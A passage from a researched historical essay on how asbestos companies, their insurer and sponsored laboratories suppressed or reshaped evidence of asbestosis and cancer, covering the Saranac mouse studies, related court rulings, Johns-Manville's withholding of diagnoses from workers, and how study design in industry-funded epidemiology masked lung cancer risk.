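Enterline wrote about the subject again in a letter to a medical journal in 1993, and David Egilman and Harriet Hardy wrote a companion piece alleging that early animal research on asbestos cancer had been manipulated. Schepers answered all three in 1995. He disputed Enterline's view of the tumours and objected to what he took to be a slur by Egilman and Hardy on Gardner, whom he called "wholly incorruptible". He blamed the sponsors and, to some extent, Vorwald for the manipulation of the record.

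According to Schepers, Enterline also argued that Gardner could not have believed his cancer finding, because he applied for money to study it further. Schepers replied that scientists often follow up results they believe. That is true, but Gardner told the National Cancer Institute that his results so far meant nothing. He seems to have thought the tumours were worth investigating in an experiment but were not enough to support a conclusion.

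Gardner's notes are clearer than the typescript about whether any of the tumours were malignant. Pratt explained in paragraph 92 that a tumour that spreads to other parts of the body is malignant, and that an adenoma does not spread. By that definition, the adenocarcinoma that had spread to one mouse's liver and spleen was a cancer. If Pratt and Schepers were reading the same notes, Pratt's statement that Gardner's notes called the tumours adenomas was right for several of the mice but wrong for this one.

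One mouse had cancer, so the defence that all the tumours were benign is wrong. But this doesn't show what caused the cancer. It was an adenocarcinoma, the type that mice develop spontaneously, so the argument from cell type that supported the German result doesn't apply. The objection about missing controls also remains.

### The controlled experiment

Saranac's later experiment had proper controls, so it is much harder to find a scientific reason for leaving it unpublished. The account of it comes from Schepers, who took part in the events and wrote about them some forty years later.

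Schepers wrote that Gardner had designed the mouse study in 1946. Vorwald wanted to use the exposure room for beryllium research, but Anthony Lanza had him run the mouse study instead. Lanza, formerly of Metropolitan Life, was now vice president of the board of the foundation that ran Saranac. The study began in 1951, for the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, with 179 exposed mice and 181 controls. This time the staff used mice that were not prone to cancer and kept the dust at about the recommended limit for American workers.

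The result at 14 months was inconclusive. The tumour rate was 9.5% in the exposed group and 5.5% in the controls, which gives a risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) of 1.73.

Vorwald's contract ran out in June 1952. He stayed another year so the study could reach 24 months, but left without finishing the report. Schepers succeeded him as director, and Lanza asked him to complete the report. All the mice had died by then. The laboratory's statistician, Stanley Kaszer, calculated that the cumulative risk ratio had risen to 5.7.

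Schepers did not give the final counts, but his other figures limit what they could have been. The share of controls with tumours could not fall below the 5.5% reached at 14 months. It also could not have gone above about 17.5%, because 5.7 times that is 100% of the exposed mice. If both rates refer to all the mice that began the study, some possible outcomes are:

| Controls with tumours by the end | Exposed mice with tumours, if the ratio was 5.7 |
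|---|---|
| 5.5% (10 of 181) | About 31% (56 of 179) |
| 10% (18 of 181) | About 57% (102 of 179) |
| 15% (27 of 181) | About 85% (153 of 179) |

Even the first line would be overwhelming evidence, since chance alone would produce so large a difference well under one time in a million. It would also mean that about 39 more exposed mice developed tumours after the fourteenth month, while no controls did. This striking change from the earlier result might be real, since tumours take time to grow, or Kaszer may have counted them in an unusual way. Finding out which would require the records of the individual animals.

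Schepers could not check what kinds of tumour the mice had, because Vorwald had taken the records and slides with him to Wayne State University. Schepers wrote that he gave the statistics to the mining association, then visited Vorwald and urged him to publish, since Vorwald was no longer bound by the sponsor's contract. Vorwald never did, and died in 1976.

None of Brown's criticisms of the first experiment applied to this one, which was designed to look for cancer, had a control group and used a suitable strain. If the account is right, a good experiment found tumours at a dust level that many people considered safe, and the result was kept private. It is less clear who was responsible. Schepers doesn't report that the association forbade publication. He suspected that Vorwald kept quiet because of his decades of work as an expert witness for asbestos companies. Lanza, an industry consultant,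 got the study started and later asked for the report.

### The missing slides

Schepers also said that he first visited Saranac in 1949, the year after the deletion, while studying at New York University. He went to find out for the South African government whether chrysotile caused cancer. By his account, Vorwald told him that the laboratory had done no cancer research on asbestos and needed none, but Schepers then came across slides of Gardner's mice, some of which had malignant tumours.

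He went on to Quebec, where he mentioned the mice to two company doctors and the mining association's lawyer. None of them had heard of the tumours. When he returned about a month later, somebody had removed the mouse slides from the files. Vorwald told him that Lanza and the men from Quebec had complained, and that Vorwald had been reprimanded for letting "a foreigner" see such sensitive data. The slides could have settled whether the tumours were benign, a question Pratt had promised to answer in the supplement.

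In his university thesis, which was also his report to the South African government, Schepers described what he had learned. He later wrote that Lanza then took him to see Brown, who asked him to withdraw the report. Schepers replied that he had already posted a copy to Johannesburg. By his account, Brown flew to South Africa to retrieve the copy, which only made the officials there more curious.

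Schepers's account is plausible, but it rests on his memory alone. He was defending the reputation of a man he admired, and he got some details wrong, such as the type of mice Gardner requested in his grant application. He also tended to see cancer where Gardner had not. He thought surviving slides showed early carcinoma in two of Gardner's guinea pigs, whereas Gardner had found no increase in tumours in that species. But Brown's letters show him collecting drafts from the sponsors in 1948, so an attempt to recover another document a year or two later would have been consistent with that.

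### What the courts decided

The jury in the Rodarmel case awarded $2 million in compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages against Honeywell and Pneumo Abex. In 2011 the Illinois Appellate Court overturned the verdict on two grounds. On the first, which was unrelated to Saranac, the judges held that in the 1950s nobody could reasonably have foreseen that dust on a worker's clothes would make his family ill, so the companies had no duty to warn Juanita Rodarmel.

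The second ground was a lack of evidence that either company had joined a conspiracy. Honeywell had inherited the liabilities of Bendix, a brake manufacturer that was not among Saranac's nine sponsors. The evidence against Bendix was that it had behaved like other asbestos companies, bought fibre from Johns-Manville, belonged to the same trade body and at times shared a director with its competitors, and the judges found all of this consistent with innocence.

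Pneumo Abex's position was different because its predecessor, American Brakeblok, had been one of the sponsors. The judges accepted that American Brakeblok, acting through Brown, had agreed with the other sponsors to conceal the tumours. They also thought it easy to infer that the sponsors had "self-serving reasons" for doing so. But under Illinois law, a conspiracy requires an agreement to do something unlawful, or to do something lawful by unlawful means. No qualified expert had testified that the tumours were scientific evidence that asbestos caused cancer, and the judges held that hiding information "devoid of significance" broke no law.

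The ruling therefore does not mean that the deletion never happened or that the sponsors acted out of concern for science. The judges said they were not qualified to assess the mouse results, and relied on the opinions of Gardner, the National Cancer Institute's reviewers and Pratt. They wrote that it was unclear whether any of the tumours were malignant, although 16 years earlier Schepers had published Gardner's note on the cancer that spread. The court did not decide whether Johns-Manville was liable, because the company was not a defendant. One of the three judges agreed with the result only because there was no duty to warn, and thought it unnecessary to rule on conspiracy.

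Illinois judges have drawn opposite conclusions from the deletion. In 2000 a state appellate court called it clear evidence that Abex and Johns-Manville had agreed to suppress health information, but the court overruled that decision in the Rodarmel case. The year after Rodarmel, it reversed another conspiracy verdict, this one for $17.9 million, over one judge's dissent, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Menssen v. Pneumo Abex Corp* (2012).

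Judges in another district of the Illinois Appellate Court disagreed in *Jones v. Pneumo Abex LLC* (2018), a case about a construction worker with lung cancer. They held that a jury could reasonably infer a conspiracy from the 1936 agreement, the deletion and the return of the draft. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019 because the lower court had set aside the earlier rulings on a procedural point without properly comparing the evidence.

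Justice Kilbride dissented. He argued that the Rodarmel ruling had depended on the mouse results being scientifically worthless, and that Lynch's 1947 letter and testimony from Arthur Frank, an expert in asbestos diseases, were now evidence to the contrary. Frank had testified that the results would have been "significant scientific evidence" on whether asbestos was linked to cancer. The trial judge had considered this testimony and thought it made no difference. The majority warned that precedent left the plaintiffs "a steep hill" to climb, but expressed no view on whether they should win and sent the case back to the appellate court for a full review.

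## What did Johns-Manville do with findings about its own workers?

In 1946, Gardner asked to see X-rays that Johns-Manville had taken on Metropolitan Life's advice. By then the two companies had been gathering evidence about asbestos workers' lungs for more than fifteen years. They published some of it in altered form, kept some private, and often did not tell the workers what they had found.

Much of the evidence appears in Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re Met Life's Motion for Judgment and [Proposed] Statement of Decision*, which a California judge wrote in 2008 after a trial without a jury. The plaintiff, Henry Plooy, had unloaded torn bags of asbestos and swept up the fibre at a Johns-Manville pipe factory between 1959 and 1963. More than forty years later he developed mesothelioma. Johns-Manville had long since gone bankrupt, so he sued Metropolitan Life, and the judge proposed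 to hold the insurer liable for helping Johns-Manville deceive its workers. Because the decision was only proposed, its conclusions carry less weight than the letters and memoranda it quotes.

### The Metropolitan Life study

Lanza, McConnell and Fehnel, who all worked for Metropolitan Life, wrote in *Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1935) that their study began in 1929, when officials from the asbestos industry asked the insurer whether the dust in their factories was a hazard and, if so, how to control it. They wrote that the industry had seemed quite unaware of asbestosis.

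Their team measured dust in five American factories, including Johns-Manville's at Manville, New Jersey, and X-rayed 126 workers picked roughly at random from those with more than three years in the industry. Lanza sent Johns-Manville the results in March 1931. According to the Alameda County Superior Court, 67 of the 126 (53%) had asbestosis and another 39 were doubtful, leaving only 20 in neither group. The disease was more common after longer exposure. This was the 1935 study in which 87% of those with more than 15 years in the industry had X-ray changes. Like Gardner's later X-ray evidence, it covered only people still employed.

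In 1932, again on the insurer's advice, Johns-Manville had all 1,140 employees at Manville examined. *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers*, a 1997 reconstruction of that survey, reports that 327 of them, or 29%, had dust disease. The lower figure is not surprising, because this survey included new employees. Of the 327, 64% had also worked with other dusts, most often coal, so asbestos may not have caused every case. The other 36%, about 118 people, had been exposed only to asbestos.

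In later records, Johns-Manville did not count a case as asbestosis if the worker had ever handled another harmful dust. That rule would have excluded about 209 of the 327 cases.

The team tested the air in the spinning areas of four of the five factories. In three of them, it held fewer than five million particles per cubic foot, the limit that the US Public Health Service would propose in 1938. Nine people who worked in spinning had asbestosis anyway. Asbestos may have been more harmful than silica at the same dust level, or the rooms may have been dustier when these people started work. The sixth conclusion of Lanza's 1931 report was that nobody could yet set a standard for dust in the air, and that asbestos might cause disease more readily than silica.

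### The lawyers' changes

Lanza had promised not to publicize the findings without the companies' consent. In late 1934 he sent Johns-Manville proofs of a version for publication, and two lawyers asked for changes.

In the 1931 report, Lanza had described asbestosis as apparently milder than silicosis. Vandiver Brown pointed out that this sentence was now missing. Hobart, an outside lawyer who defended the company in asbestos cases, wanted to delete the suggestion that asbestos might cause disease more readily than another dust. New Jersey legislators were considering whether to compensate workers with asbestosis, and the company had been telling them that asbestosis was very different from silicosis. Hobart wrote that an official report with the same conclusion would be very helpful if the company decided to oppose the bill.

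Brown forwarded Hobart's comments to Lanza on 21 December and wrote that he was confident Lanza and McConnell would "give us this 'break'". Two weeks later, *Public Health Reports*, a US government journal, published the paper with both changes. By the judge's account, the published paper also lacked the statement that nobody could yet set a dust standard, though Hobart had been willing to keep it.

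Nobody produced the proofs at the trial. The judge inferred the changes from the lawyers' letters, the 1931 report and the published paper. Together, these are good evidence that the lawyers saw the proofs and got the changes they asked for. *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* adds that the industry had a sentence about fatal asbestosis removed. The judge's account of the letters does not mention that request.

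Brown's request is much easier to defend than Hobart's. Brown was asking Lanza to restore an opinion he had held. Lanza had written that asbestosis seemed milder, and documents from the time suggest that the doctors who ran the 1932 survey agreed. The nine cases in spinning were a real reason to suspect that asbestos was dangerous at low dust levels, and Hobart wanted that suspicion deleted because of its effect on a bill. He could have argued that the rooms used to be dustier, but the judge found that Johns-Manville had offered no scientific or medical justification for any of the changes.

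Metropolitan Life also studied four asbestos mines and their mills in Quebec, one of which Johns-Manville operated. The investigators found considerable asbestosis among both miners and mill workers. Metropolitan Life sent the report to Johns-Manville in July 1931 on the same promise of confidentiality, and nobody ever published it.

Lanza then repeatedly claimed the opposite. In a 1933 speech he said that mining carried no asbestos hazard, and he made much the same claim in articles in 1939 and 1940. In 1942 he told a Massachusetts health official that asbestosis occurred in asbestos fabricators but not in miners. In 1945 a correspondent warned him that a planned clinic in the mining area would "uncover a lot of old asbestosis". Making these claims was worse than cutting a tentative sentence from a paper, because Lanza gave doctors and officials a conclusion that his own company's unpublished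 study contradicted.

### The Simpson and Brown letters

Nine months after the 1935 paper came out, the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, for permission to print an article on asbestosis. Simpson's company had reason to know about the disease. Its Manheim plant was another of the five factories in the study, and Metropolitan Life had X-rayed 20 workers there and found definite asbestos damage in ten.

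The editor of *Asbestos* reminded Simpson that "for certain obvious reasons" he had always asked the magazine to publish nothing about asbestosis, and that she had respected his wishes. Her letter appears in a 1978 news story that Common Dreams (2024) reposted. Five days after her letter, on 1 October 1935, Simpson wrote to Brown that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". He added that they should not lose track of the articles on asbestosis and dust control in British trade magazines, and praised *Asbestos* for not reprinting them.

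*Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* quotes two fragments of the correspondence. In one, the men agree that asbestosis should "receive the minimum of publicity". In the other, Brown refers to an "ostrich-like" attitude, but the fragment is too short to show whether he was defending the silence or criticising it.

Both men had recent reasons to dislike publicity. In 1933 Johns-Manville had settled eleven lawsuits by workers who said they had asbestosis, and the workers' lawyer had promised to bring no more. In January 1935 Brown attended a meeting in Pittsburgh of about 50 industries worried about dust disease claims. He told them that asbestos companies did not want the public or their employees to associate them with silicosis, but that Johns-Manville would probably cooperate if it could avoid undue publicity.

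Doctors could already read about asbestosis in medical journals, so leaving it out of the magazine mainly affected people in the trade. The letters show that the heads of a trade magazine and two competing companies were managing what those people read, but not that either man doubted the disease was real.

Many websites get Simpson's job wrong. *Five Decades of Deceit*, a page on an asbestos lawyers' website that also contains the longer quotation from his letter, describes him as president of Johns-Manville. He ran a competitor and was writing to Johns-Manville's lawyer, so the letter is evidence of contact between two companies. That matters a great deal to anyone trying to prove that they acted together.

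### What the company told its workers

Johns-Manville considered warning its workers as early as 1932. The following year, the doctor at its factory in Waukegan, Illinois, proposed posters warning that the dust was harmful. A memorandum of his questions to Lanza records the reply that the hazard probably did not justify posters, especially given "the extraordinary legal situation".

The doctor also asked about a man who had developed asbestosis after six years in a very dusty room but was not disabled. The doctor wanted to move him to another part of the plant. Lanza replied that if the man was "well along in years" and showed no disability, it might be as well to leave him alone. Metropolitan Life disputed that the memorandum was genuine. The judge accepted it, partly because the insurer had admitted it was genuine in an earlier case and partly because it resembled Lanza's other writing.

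In 1949, Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville doctor in Quebec, faced the same choice on a larger scale. He had studied the X-rays of 708 of the company's Canadian workers, and a confidential memorandum accompanied his results. According to the Alameda County Superior Court, the memorandum reflected a practice of not telling an older worker about his lung condition or moving him out of the dust, so that "the company can benefit by his many years of experience".

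Smith classed only four of the 708 men's X-rays as negative. Yet when he published the study in 1955, he reported that 649 of the men had normal X-rays. The judge inferred that Smith had merged some of his original classes, and hardly any other explanation fits the figures.

| Class in 1949 | Smith's description in 1949 | Apparent class in 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Essentially normal and healthy lungs | Normal |
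| Mil + | Slightly heavier shadows at the roots of the lungs, considered normal | Normal |
| P1 | Very early signs of non-specific scarring beyond the lung roots | Normal |
| P2 | Advanced non-specific scarring | Marked changes, but not typical of asbestosis |
| A1 | Early asbestosis | Definite asbestosis |

To get from four to 649, Smith had to add 645 men from the "Mil +" and "P1" classes. Adding the "Mil +" men was consistent with his memorandum, because he had already called their X-rays normal in 1949, so it is misleading to say that all but four of the men were ill. But he had privately recorded early scarring in the lungs of the "P1" men. How badly the published figure misled readers depends on how many of the 645 were in that class.

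A man who knew he had an incurable disease could at least try to get away from the dust. A company doctor might have argued that telling him would only frighten him, but Johns-Manville had a particular reason to think that getting away would help, given what Saranac had told it in 1948 about the disease after exposure ended.

Smith later became the company's medical director. At a meeting of its managers in late 1955, he told them that medical ethics, and in many places the law, required company doctors to discuss examination results with each employee. But a few years later, he told other company doctors to clip a handwritten note to any X-ray that showed early signs of disease. Somebody would remove and destroy the note after a conference on the case. Smith explained that this would leave nothing in the company's records about a diagnosis up to that point.

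By January 1963 Johns-Manville had a list of 71 "red slips", workers its doctors had diagnosed with a dust disease caused by their work. Twenty-five of them did not know their diagnosis. A doctor had advised keeping them out of toxic dust, but they were not necessarily in dust-free jobs. In a company memorandum, the writer accepted that there were moral and ethical reasons to tell them, but worried that doing so within a few weeks might cause "an undesirable panic or near panic".

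A Johns-Manville employee wrote in 1979 that the company's practice of not telling people about their illnesses had lasted into the early 1970s. One former company doctor testified that he had informed workers at his plant on his own initiative, but the judge found no convincing evidence that the company had a policy of telling them.

### The divided cancer files

Doctors knew that Johns-Manville workers had lung scarring and did not tell them. Even the doctors may not have known how many cancer cases there were in Quebec.

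Schepers wrote that when he visited Quebec in 1949, Smith and Paul Cartier, the doctor at the Thetford mines' clinic, knew of six lung cancers among about 6,000 current workers but did not think their asbestos caused cancer. Both men were astonished when Schepers told them about the eleven cases in the Saranac file, which Ivan Sabourin, the mining association's lawyer, had taken to Gardner.

There were therefore at least 17 known cases, and apparently no doctor had seen them all until Schepers combined the two groups. Sabourin explained that Smith and Cartier were responsible only for current employees, and that he was collecting the other cases because workers had begun to demand compensation for lung cancer. This arrangement could hide a pattern even if nobody planned a cover-up. Asbestos cancers appear long after exposure, so Smith and Cartier were looking at the group in which they would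 find the fewest.

Schepers thought that 17 cases in so small a workforce suggested a serious problem. The count is inconclusive, however, because the 6,000 workers were current employees and some of the patients had left, so dividing 17 by 6,000 does not give a meaningful rate. Schepers also did not say how many lung cancers he would have expected in similar men who had never worked with asbestos. The two mesotheliomas were stronger evidence because the disease is so rare, although doctors knew much less about its cause in 1949.

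According to Schepers, Smith soon wrote a report that mentioned the eleven Saranac cases but left out his own six. Schepers suspected that Smith wanted to disclose the eleven before they became public through South Africa, where Schepers had sent a copy of his own report. Schepers also wrote that the Saranac file eventually grew to more than 70 cases, which Braun and Truan probably did not know about when they published a study of Quebec miners in 1958.

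### The warning label

On 1 October 1968 a Johns-Manville sales manager told Bendix, the brake manufacturer, that every bag of chrysotile would soon carry a caution label. The label advised people to use protective devices because "inhalation of this material over long periods may be harmful". It did not name any disease or define "long periods". The Alameda judge found that Johns-Manville had known since the mid-1950s that, in most medical opinion, asbestos was a possible cause of lung cancer.

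Even this label worried one of the company's customers. In a letter marked "Personal", a manager warned a company medical director that the label could have repercussions at Winchester if workers there became concerned about their health. He asked for comments he could use "in rebuttal" to their questions. The Illinois Appellate Court took him to be a Bendix manager, although elsewhere in its opinion it described the Winchester plant as Abex's.

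In January 1969 Johns-Manville sent Bendix a position paper, *Asbestos and Human Health*, that was much more specific than the label. It listed asbestosis, lung cancer and mesothelioma as known or suspected risks. Within about three months, a corporate customer had the names of the diseases, but workers opening the bags still had only the label and depended on their employers to tell them more. When government inspectors visited the Winchester plant in 1975, most of the employees they questioned said that asbestos warnings had appeared on the mixing boxes one day and that nobody had explained them.

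### How the documents came out

Very little of this would be known without lawsuits. Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making says that Simpson kept his correspondence in a company vault, in a file labelled "Dust". The collection of about 6,000 documents came to light in 1977, 42 years after his letter to Brown. Schepers wrote that some of the cancer reports he had sent to asbestos companies also resurfaced in litigation, through subpoenas and what he called raids on old files.

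Lawyers chose much of this material to win cases, so it is not a fair sample of what a company's staff wrote. In the Rodarmel trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers spent days taking the jury through memoranda and dust counts from factories where Juanita Rodarmel's husband had never worked.

The Plooy case partly checks this kind of selection, because Metropolitan Life's lawyers had good reason to find documents more favorable to Johns-Manville. They produced instructions to control dust, a manual requiring doctors to record their opinions, and Smith's 1955 talk on medical ethics. But none of the company's industrial hygiene documents they submitted mentioned warning workers about asbestos. This absence is stronger evidence than the plaintiff's exhibits alone could provide, though it still depends on which documents had survived.

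Charles Roemer of UNARCO testified about a meeting in 1942 or 1943 at which he told Brown and his brother, the president of Johns-Manville, that UNARCO notified workers when it found changes in their lungs. By his account, one of the brothers called this foolish. Roemer said he asked whether they would let people work until they dropped dead, and was told, "Yes. We save a lot of money that way." The story fits Johns-Manville's later conduct, but it needs more caution than a document would, because Roemer was recalling a conversation and his account made his own employer look good. Former UNARCO workers testified in the Rodarmel case that UNARCO had never warned them about asbestos.

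The files also have gaps that lawsuits could not fill. If the doctors followed Smith's instructions, they destroyed their notes after each conference, and the 1963 plan for workers with possible early disease was to destroy their "pink slips" and any records that referred to them. Other asbestos companies may have behaved better than Johns-Manville or just as badly. There is often too little evidence to tell when nobody sued a company and forced it to open its files.

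## How did study design decide what industry-funded research could find?

A researcher can count every death accurately, publish all the results and still miss a hazard. When diseases develop as slowly as the asbestos cancers, the findings depend heavily on choices the researcher makes before collecting any data: whom to include, how long to follow them and whom to compare them with.

### How a fivefold risk can almost disappear

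Studies of workers often begin with a company's current employees, because the company has their addresses and medical records. Like the X-rays that reassured Gardner, such a study misses anyone who fell ill after leaving, and many of the people it includes started recently. A study that stops before the latency period has passed also misses the cases that appear later.

Suppose that asbestos has no effect on cancer risk for the first 20 years after exposure begins, and then raises it to five times normal. If *s* is the share of the group that has passed 20 years, the risk for the whole group, compared with normal, is:

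(1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × 5 = 1 + 4*s*

If 10% of the group have passed 20 years, the group's relative risk is 1.4. If the researcher leaves out retirees and only 2% have passed that point, it falls to 1.08, even though the risk to a man who has passed 20 years is the same in both studies.

An excess of 8% is also very hard to distinguish from chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result when the true figure is 1.4, they need a group in which about 44 people would die of the cancer anyway. When the true figure is 1.08, they need about 1,000 such deaths.

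Lung cancer is much more common in older people, but the example assumes the same normal risk at every age. If the 10% who had passed 20 years were old enough to account for 30% of the cancers expected without asbestos, the figure for the whole group would be 2.2. Leaving out the oldest workers therefore hides more of the risk than the example suggests.

The comparison group can also hide excess deaths. People with jobs are on average healthier than the general population, which includes those too ill to work. *Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories*, a study of a Russian chrysotile operation, found that men's overall death rate was 14% below that of the surrounding region, mainly because fewer died of circulatory disease. Judged by total deaths alone, the work might have seemed good for the men's health, but lung cancer deaths were higher than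 expected among those with heavier dust exposure.

### The Quebec miners

In 1956 Kenneth Smith of Johns-Manville and Paul Cartier, the doctor at the Thetford mines' clinic, suggested a study of lung cancer among Quebec's asbestos miners. The Quebec Asbestos Mining Association commissioned it from the Industrial Hygiene Foundation in Pittsburgh. Braun and Walmer reported the results to the association in *An Epidemiological Study of Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners* (1957), and Braun and Truan published *Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners* in 1958.

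Braun and Walmer reasonably objected that most earlier research counted cancers found at autopsy in people with asbestosis, since doctors tend to send pathologists their unusual cases. They wanted to study a defined group of workers, healthy as well as sick, and compare its death rate with other people's. They included every man at the two main mining centres, Asbestos and Thetford Mines, who had at least five years' exposure and was on the employment rolls in 1950. They followed these men through 1955, including those who left, and lost track of only 133 of 6,091.

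But the study excluded men who had left before 1950. The men it included were 41 on average, and about two-thirds were under 45, an age at which lung cancer is rare. Nine men had proven lung cancer and three more had suspected lung cancer. Braun and Walmer compared these deaths with the rates for men of the same age in Quebec. The expected deaths below, which cover six years, follow from their rates and numbers of men.

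| Age | Men | Expected lung cancer deaths | Proven | Proven and suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 44 | 3,901 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 to 54 | 1,124 | 1.7 | 1 | 3 |
| 55 to 64 | 615 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 65 and over | 315 | 1.7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 5,955 | 6.3 | 9 | 12 |

Braun and Walmer concluded that the miners did not have a significantly higher death rate from lung cancer than comparable parts of the general population. They tested each age group separately, which left very few deaths in each. With all ages combined, chance would produce nine or more deaths about 18% of the time and 12 or more about 3% of the time, so the conclusion depended on whether three doubtful diagnoses were counted as lung cancer. The researchers checked their list of deaths case by case with the doctors in charge at the mines.

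They explained that they treated the three cases separately because only one of the death certificates gave lung cancer as the cause, so the provincial statistics would probably have missed the other two. Counting that one case brings the total to ten deaths, which is still not statistically significant. But if the miners' true risk was 40% above normal, a study of this size had only about a one in six chance of producing a significant result.

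The choice of comparison population also affected the results. Quebec's average included Montreal, where lung cancer was much more common than in the countryside. Braun and Walmer had figures for eight counties far from the mines, which suggest a rate little more than half the provincial average. If that was true at every age, the expected number of deaths among the miners would fall to about three, and chance would produce nine less than 1% of the time. This probably exaggerates the excess, since country doctors may have missed cancers that the mines' clinics would have found. Still, the researchers had a rural baseline but used it only to compare whole counties, where most people were not miners.

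Some of their other reasoning was weak. They estimated that at least 50,000 people worldwide had worked with asbestos for 20 years, a total of a million years of exposure, and divided the roughly 150 published cases of lung cancer with asbestosis by that total. The resulting rate was low only because they assumed that every case in the world had been published.

Braun and Walmer also demanded stronger evidence against asbestos than against cigarettes. All 12 men with proven or suspected lung cancer smoked, which they called strongly suggestive. But 79% of the miners smoked, so even if smoking made no difference, there was about a 6% chance that all 12 would be smokers. They were right about cigarettes, as other research had already shown, but their own evidence against smoking was no stronger than the evidence against asbestos that they set aside.

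One result was unwelcome to the sponsor. Of the 32 men who died with recorded asbestosis, four had proven lung cancer, compared with the 1.6 that Braun and Walmer would have expected. The difference was significant by their own test, and they wrote that miners with asbestosis did seem more likely to develop cancer. They then suggested that this finding was false, because the mines' doctors had recorded far too few cases of asbestosis. If just 20 of the other men who died had also had the disease, the link would no longer be significant. That explanation is possible. They also recommended that outside doctors read all the miners' X-rays and that the study continue, and neither recommendation seems like an attempt to hide anything.

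*Exposing the "Mystery" of ABC* (Egilman, Connolly and Fehnel, 2002) says that researchers on a 1957 study funded by the association deleted all references to lung cancer before presenting their results. If that refers to this study, the claim cannot be literally true, because the published paper has lung cancer in its title. The sponsor had more reason to want the conclusion about asbestosis removed than any other passage. But the 2002 paper quotes neither version, so its claim does not establish that anyone cut that conclusion.

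Another omission may have been more serious. Braun and Walmer listed all 33 lung cancer cases known at the two centres since 1940, of which 19 were proven. They thanked Ivan Sabourin, the association's lawyer, for arranging their contacts, but probably did not know about the separate file of former workers' cancers that Schepers described. Their list also included a recent mesothelioma, which they classed as a suspected lung cancer. Because they had asked only about lung cancer, they did not follow up the disease that most clearly points to asbestos.

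### Studies with a different design

In the British government's inquiry of 1930, Merewether and his colleague Price examined 363 asbestos textile workers and found scarring in 95 (26%). Among those with 20 or more years in the industry, the figure was about 80%. This inquiry, too, examined people who were still at work, but asbestosis was so common and appeared so much sooner than cancer that even this design could detect it.

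Richard Doll accounted for the latency of cancer by studying only men who had worked long enough for it to develop. In 1953 Turner & Newall, Britain's largest asbestos company, asked him to assess lung cancer at its factory in Rochdale. Doll followed 113 men who had spent 20 or more years in jobs that could have exposed them to asbestos. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* records that 11 of them died of lung cancer, compared with an expected 0.8. The result was far clearer than Braun and Walmer's, although Doll's group was only about one-fiftieth the size of theirs.

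Part of the contrast reflects a real difference in risk. Rochdale's workers made textiles, and studies of chrysotile have generally found higher risks in textile factories than in mines. Braun and Walmer therefore probably did not miss a risk as large as the one Doll found.

Doll had no smoking histories. Schachtman Law's *The Last Squirmish Between Irving Selikoff and Sir Richard Doll*, a post on a defence lawyer's blog, discusses this gap. But smoking could not explain a result this large. If smokers had ten times the risk of non-smokers and 70% of men smoked, a group made up entirely of smokers would have only about 1.4 times the average risk, while the men at Rochdale had nearly 14 times.

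*The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology* (Tweedale, 2007) uses Turner & Newall's own archive to trace the history of Doll's study. The company tried to stop publication, but Doll published anyway in 1955. However, he revised the drafts to suggest that dust regulations introduced in 1931 had eliminated the lung cancer hazard, and some historians suspect company pressure. It was too early to know whether the regulations had worked, because a man hired in 1933 had been exposed for only 20 years when Doll began.

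Doll updated the study in the mid-1960s and again thought the hazard might have disappeared, though it was too soon to be confident. By 1961 only 198 men had worked in the factory for 20 or more years. Irving Selikoff, an American physician, objected that Doll should have followed them for at least 30 years. In the 1970s Doll and a younger statistician, Julian Peto, found excess lung cancer among workers first exposed after 1933, which supported Selikoff's objection.

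Tweedale reports that by then Turner & Newall had persuaded Doll and Peto to publish only with its approval. In 1977 the company asked for changes to a paper by Peto, who accepted some and refused others, and the main findings appeared in *The Lancet* the next year. Doll later acknowledged that the company had given £50,000 to Green College, the Oxford college he had headed, in recognition of the work. Doll had defied the company in 1955 and was on much friendlier terms with it later, but none of this proves that his calculations were wrong.

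The Rochdale studies also left out most of the people at risk. Builders, electricians and plumbers worked with asbestos for decades but were never employed by an asbestos company. In a report published by the British government in 1985, Doll and Peto estimated that indirect exposure to asbestos in buildings caused no more than one death a year. Ten years later, Peto and others found that a quarter of the mesothelioma deaths they studied were among building and maintenance workers. Peto agreed that concentrating on factories had been a mistake, but said this was clear only in hindsight. Selikoff and others had warned about builders in the 1960s.

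Selikoff (1964) used a trade union's records, which covered men even when they changed employers, to trace 632 insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943. The study followed them through 1962, so every man still alive at the end had first been exposed at least 20 years earlier. Deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining were nearly seven times the expected number.

Defence lawyers have criticised Selikoff at length. Schachtman Law's *Selikoff Timeline & Asbestos Litigation History (Revised)* makes several complaints:

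- Selikoff did not disclose funding from the union, or testimony for workers who were claiming compensation.
- Union members knew what Selikoff was looking for before answering questions about smoking, and had a motive to say they smoked less than they did.
- In a comparison published in 1972, Selikoff saw signs of asbestos disease in chest X-rays more often than other experts did.
- Selikoff treated all types of asbestos as equally dangerous, although insulation workers had handled other types besides chrysotile.
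- Selikoff's group did not publish a 1984 study of submarine builders whose results, according to the blog, did not fit its earlier claims.

The missing disclosures are a fair criticism, and a union helping its members win compensation has an interest in the outcome, just as a company does. Reading X-rays too freely would inflate the number of asbestosis cases, but it would not add deaths to Selikoff's 1964 count. Misreported smoking could distort estimates of how smoking and asbestos combine, but smoking alone could not explain a sevenfold excess, just as it could not explain Doll's result. The objection about fibre types is the most important for Quebec, because a high risk among men who had handled several kinds of asbestos does not show how dangerous chrysotile is by itself.

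### The dispute over the McGill studies

In 1966 researchers at McGill University in Montreal, led by the epidemiologist Corbett McDonald, began following about 11,000 Quebec asbestos miners. The Quebec Asbestos Mining Association funded the study. *The 1891-1920 birth cohort of Quebec chrysotile miners and millers* (Liddell, McDonald and McDonald, 1997) extended the follow-up to 1992.

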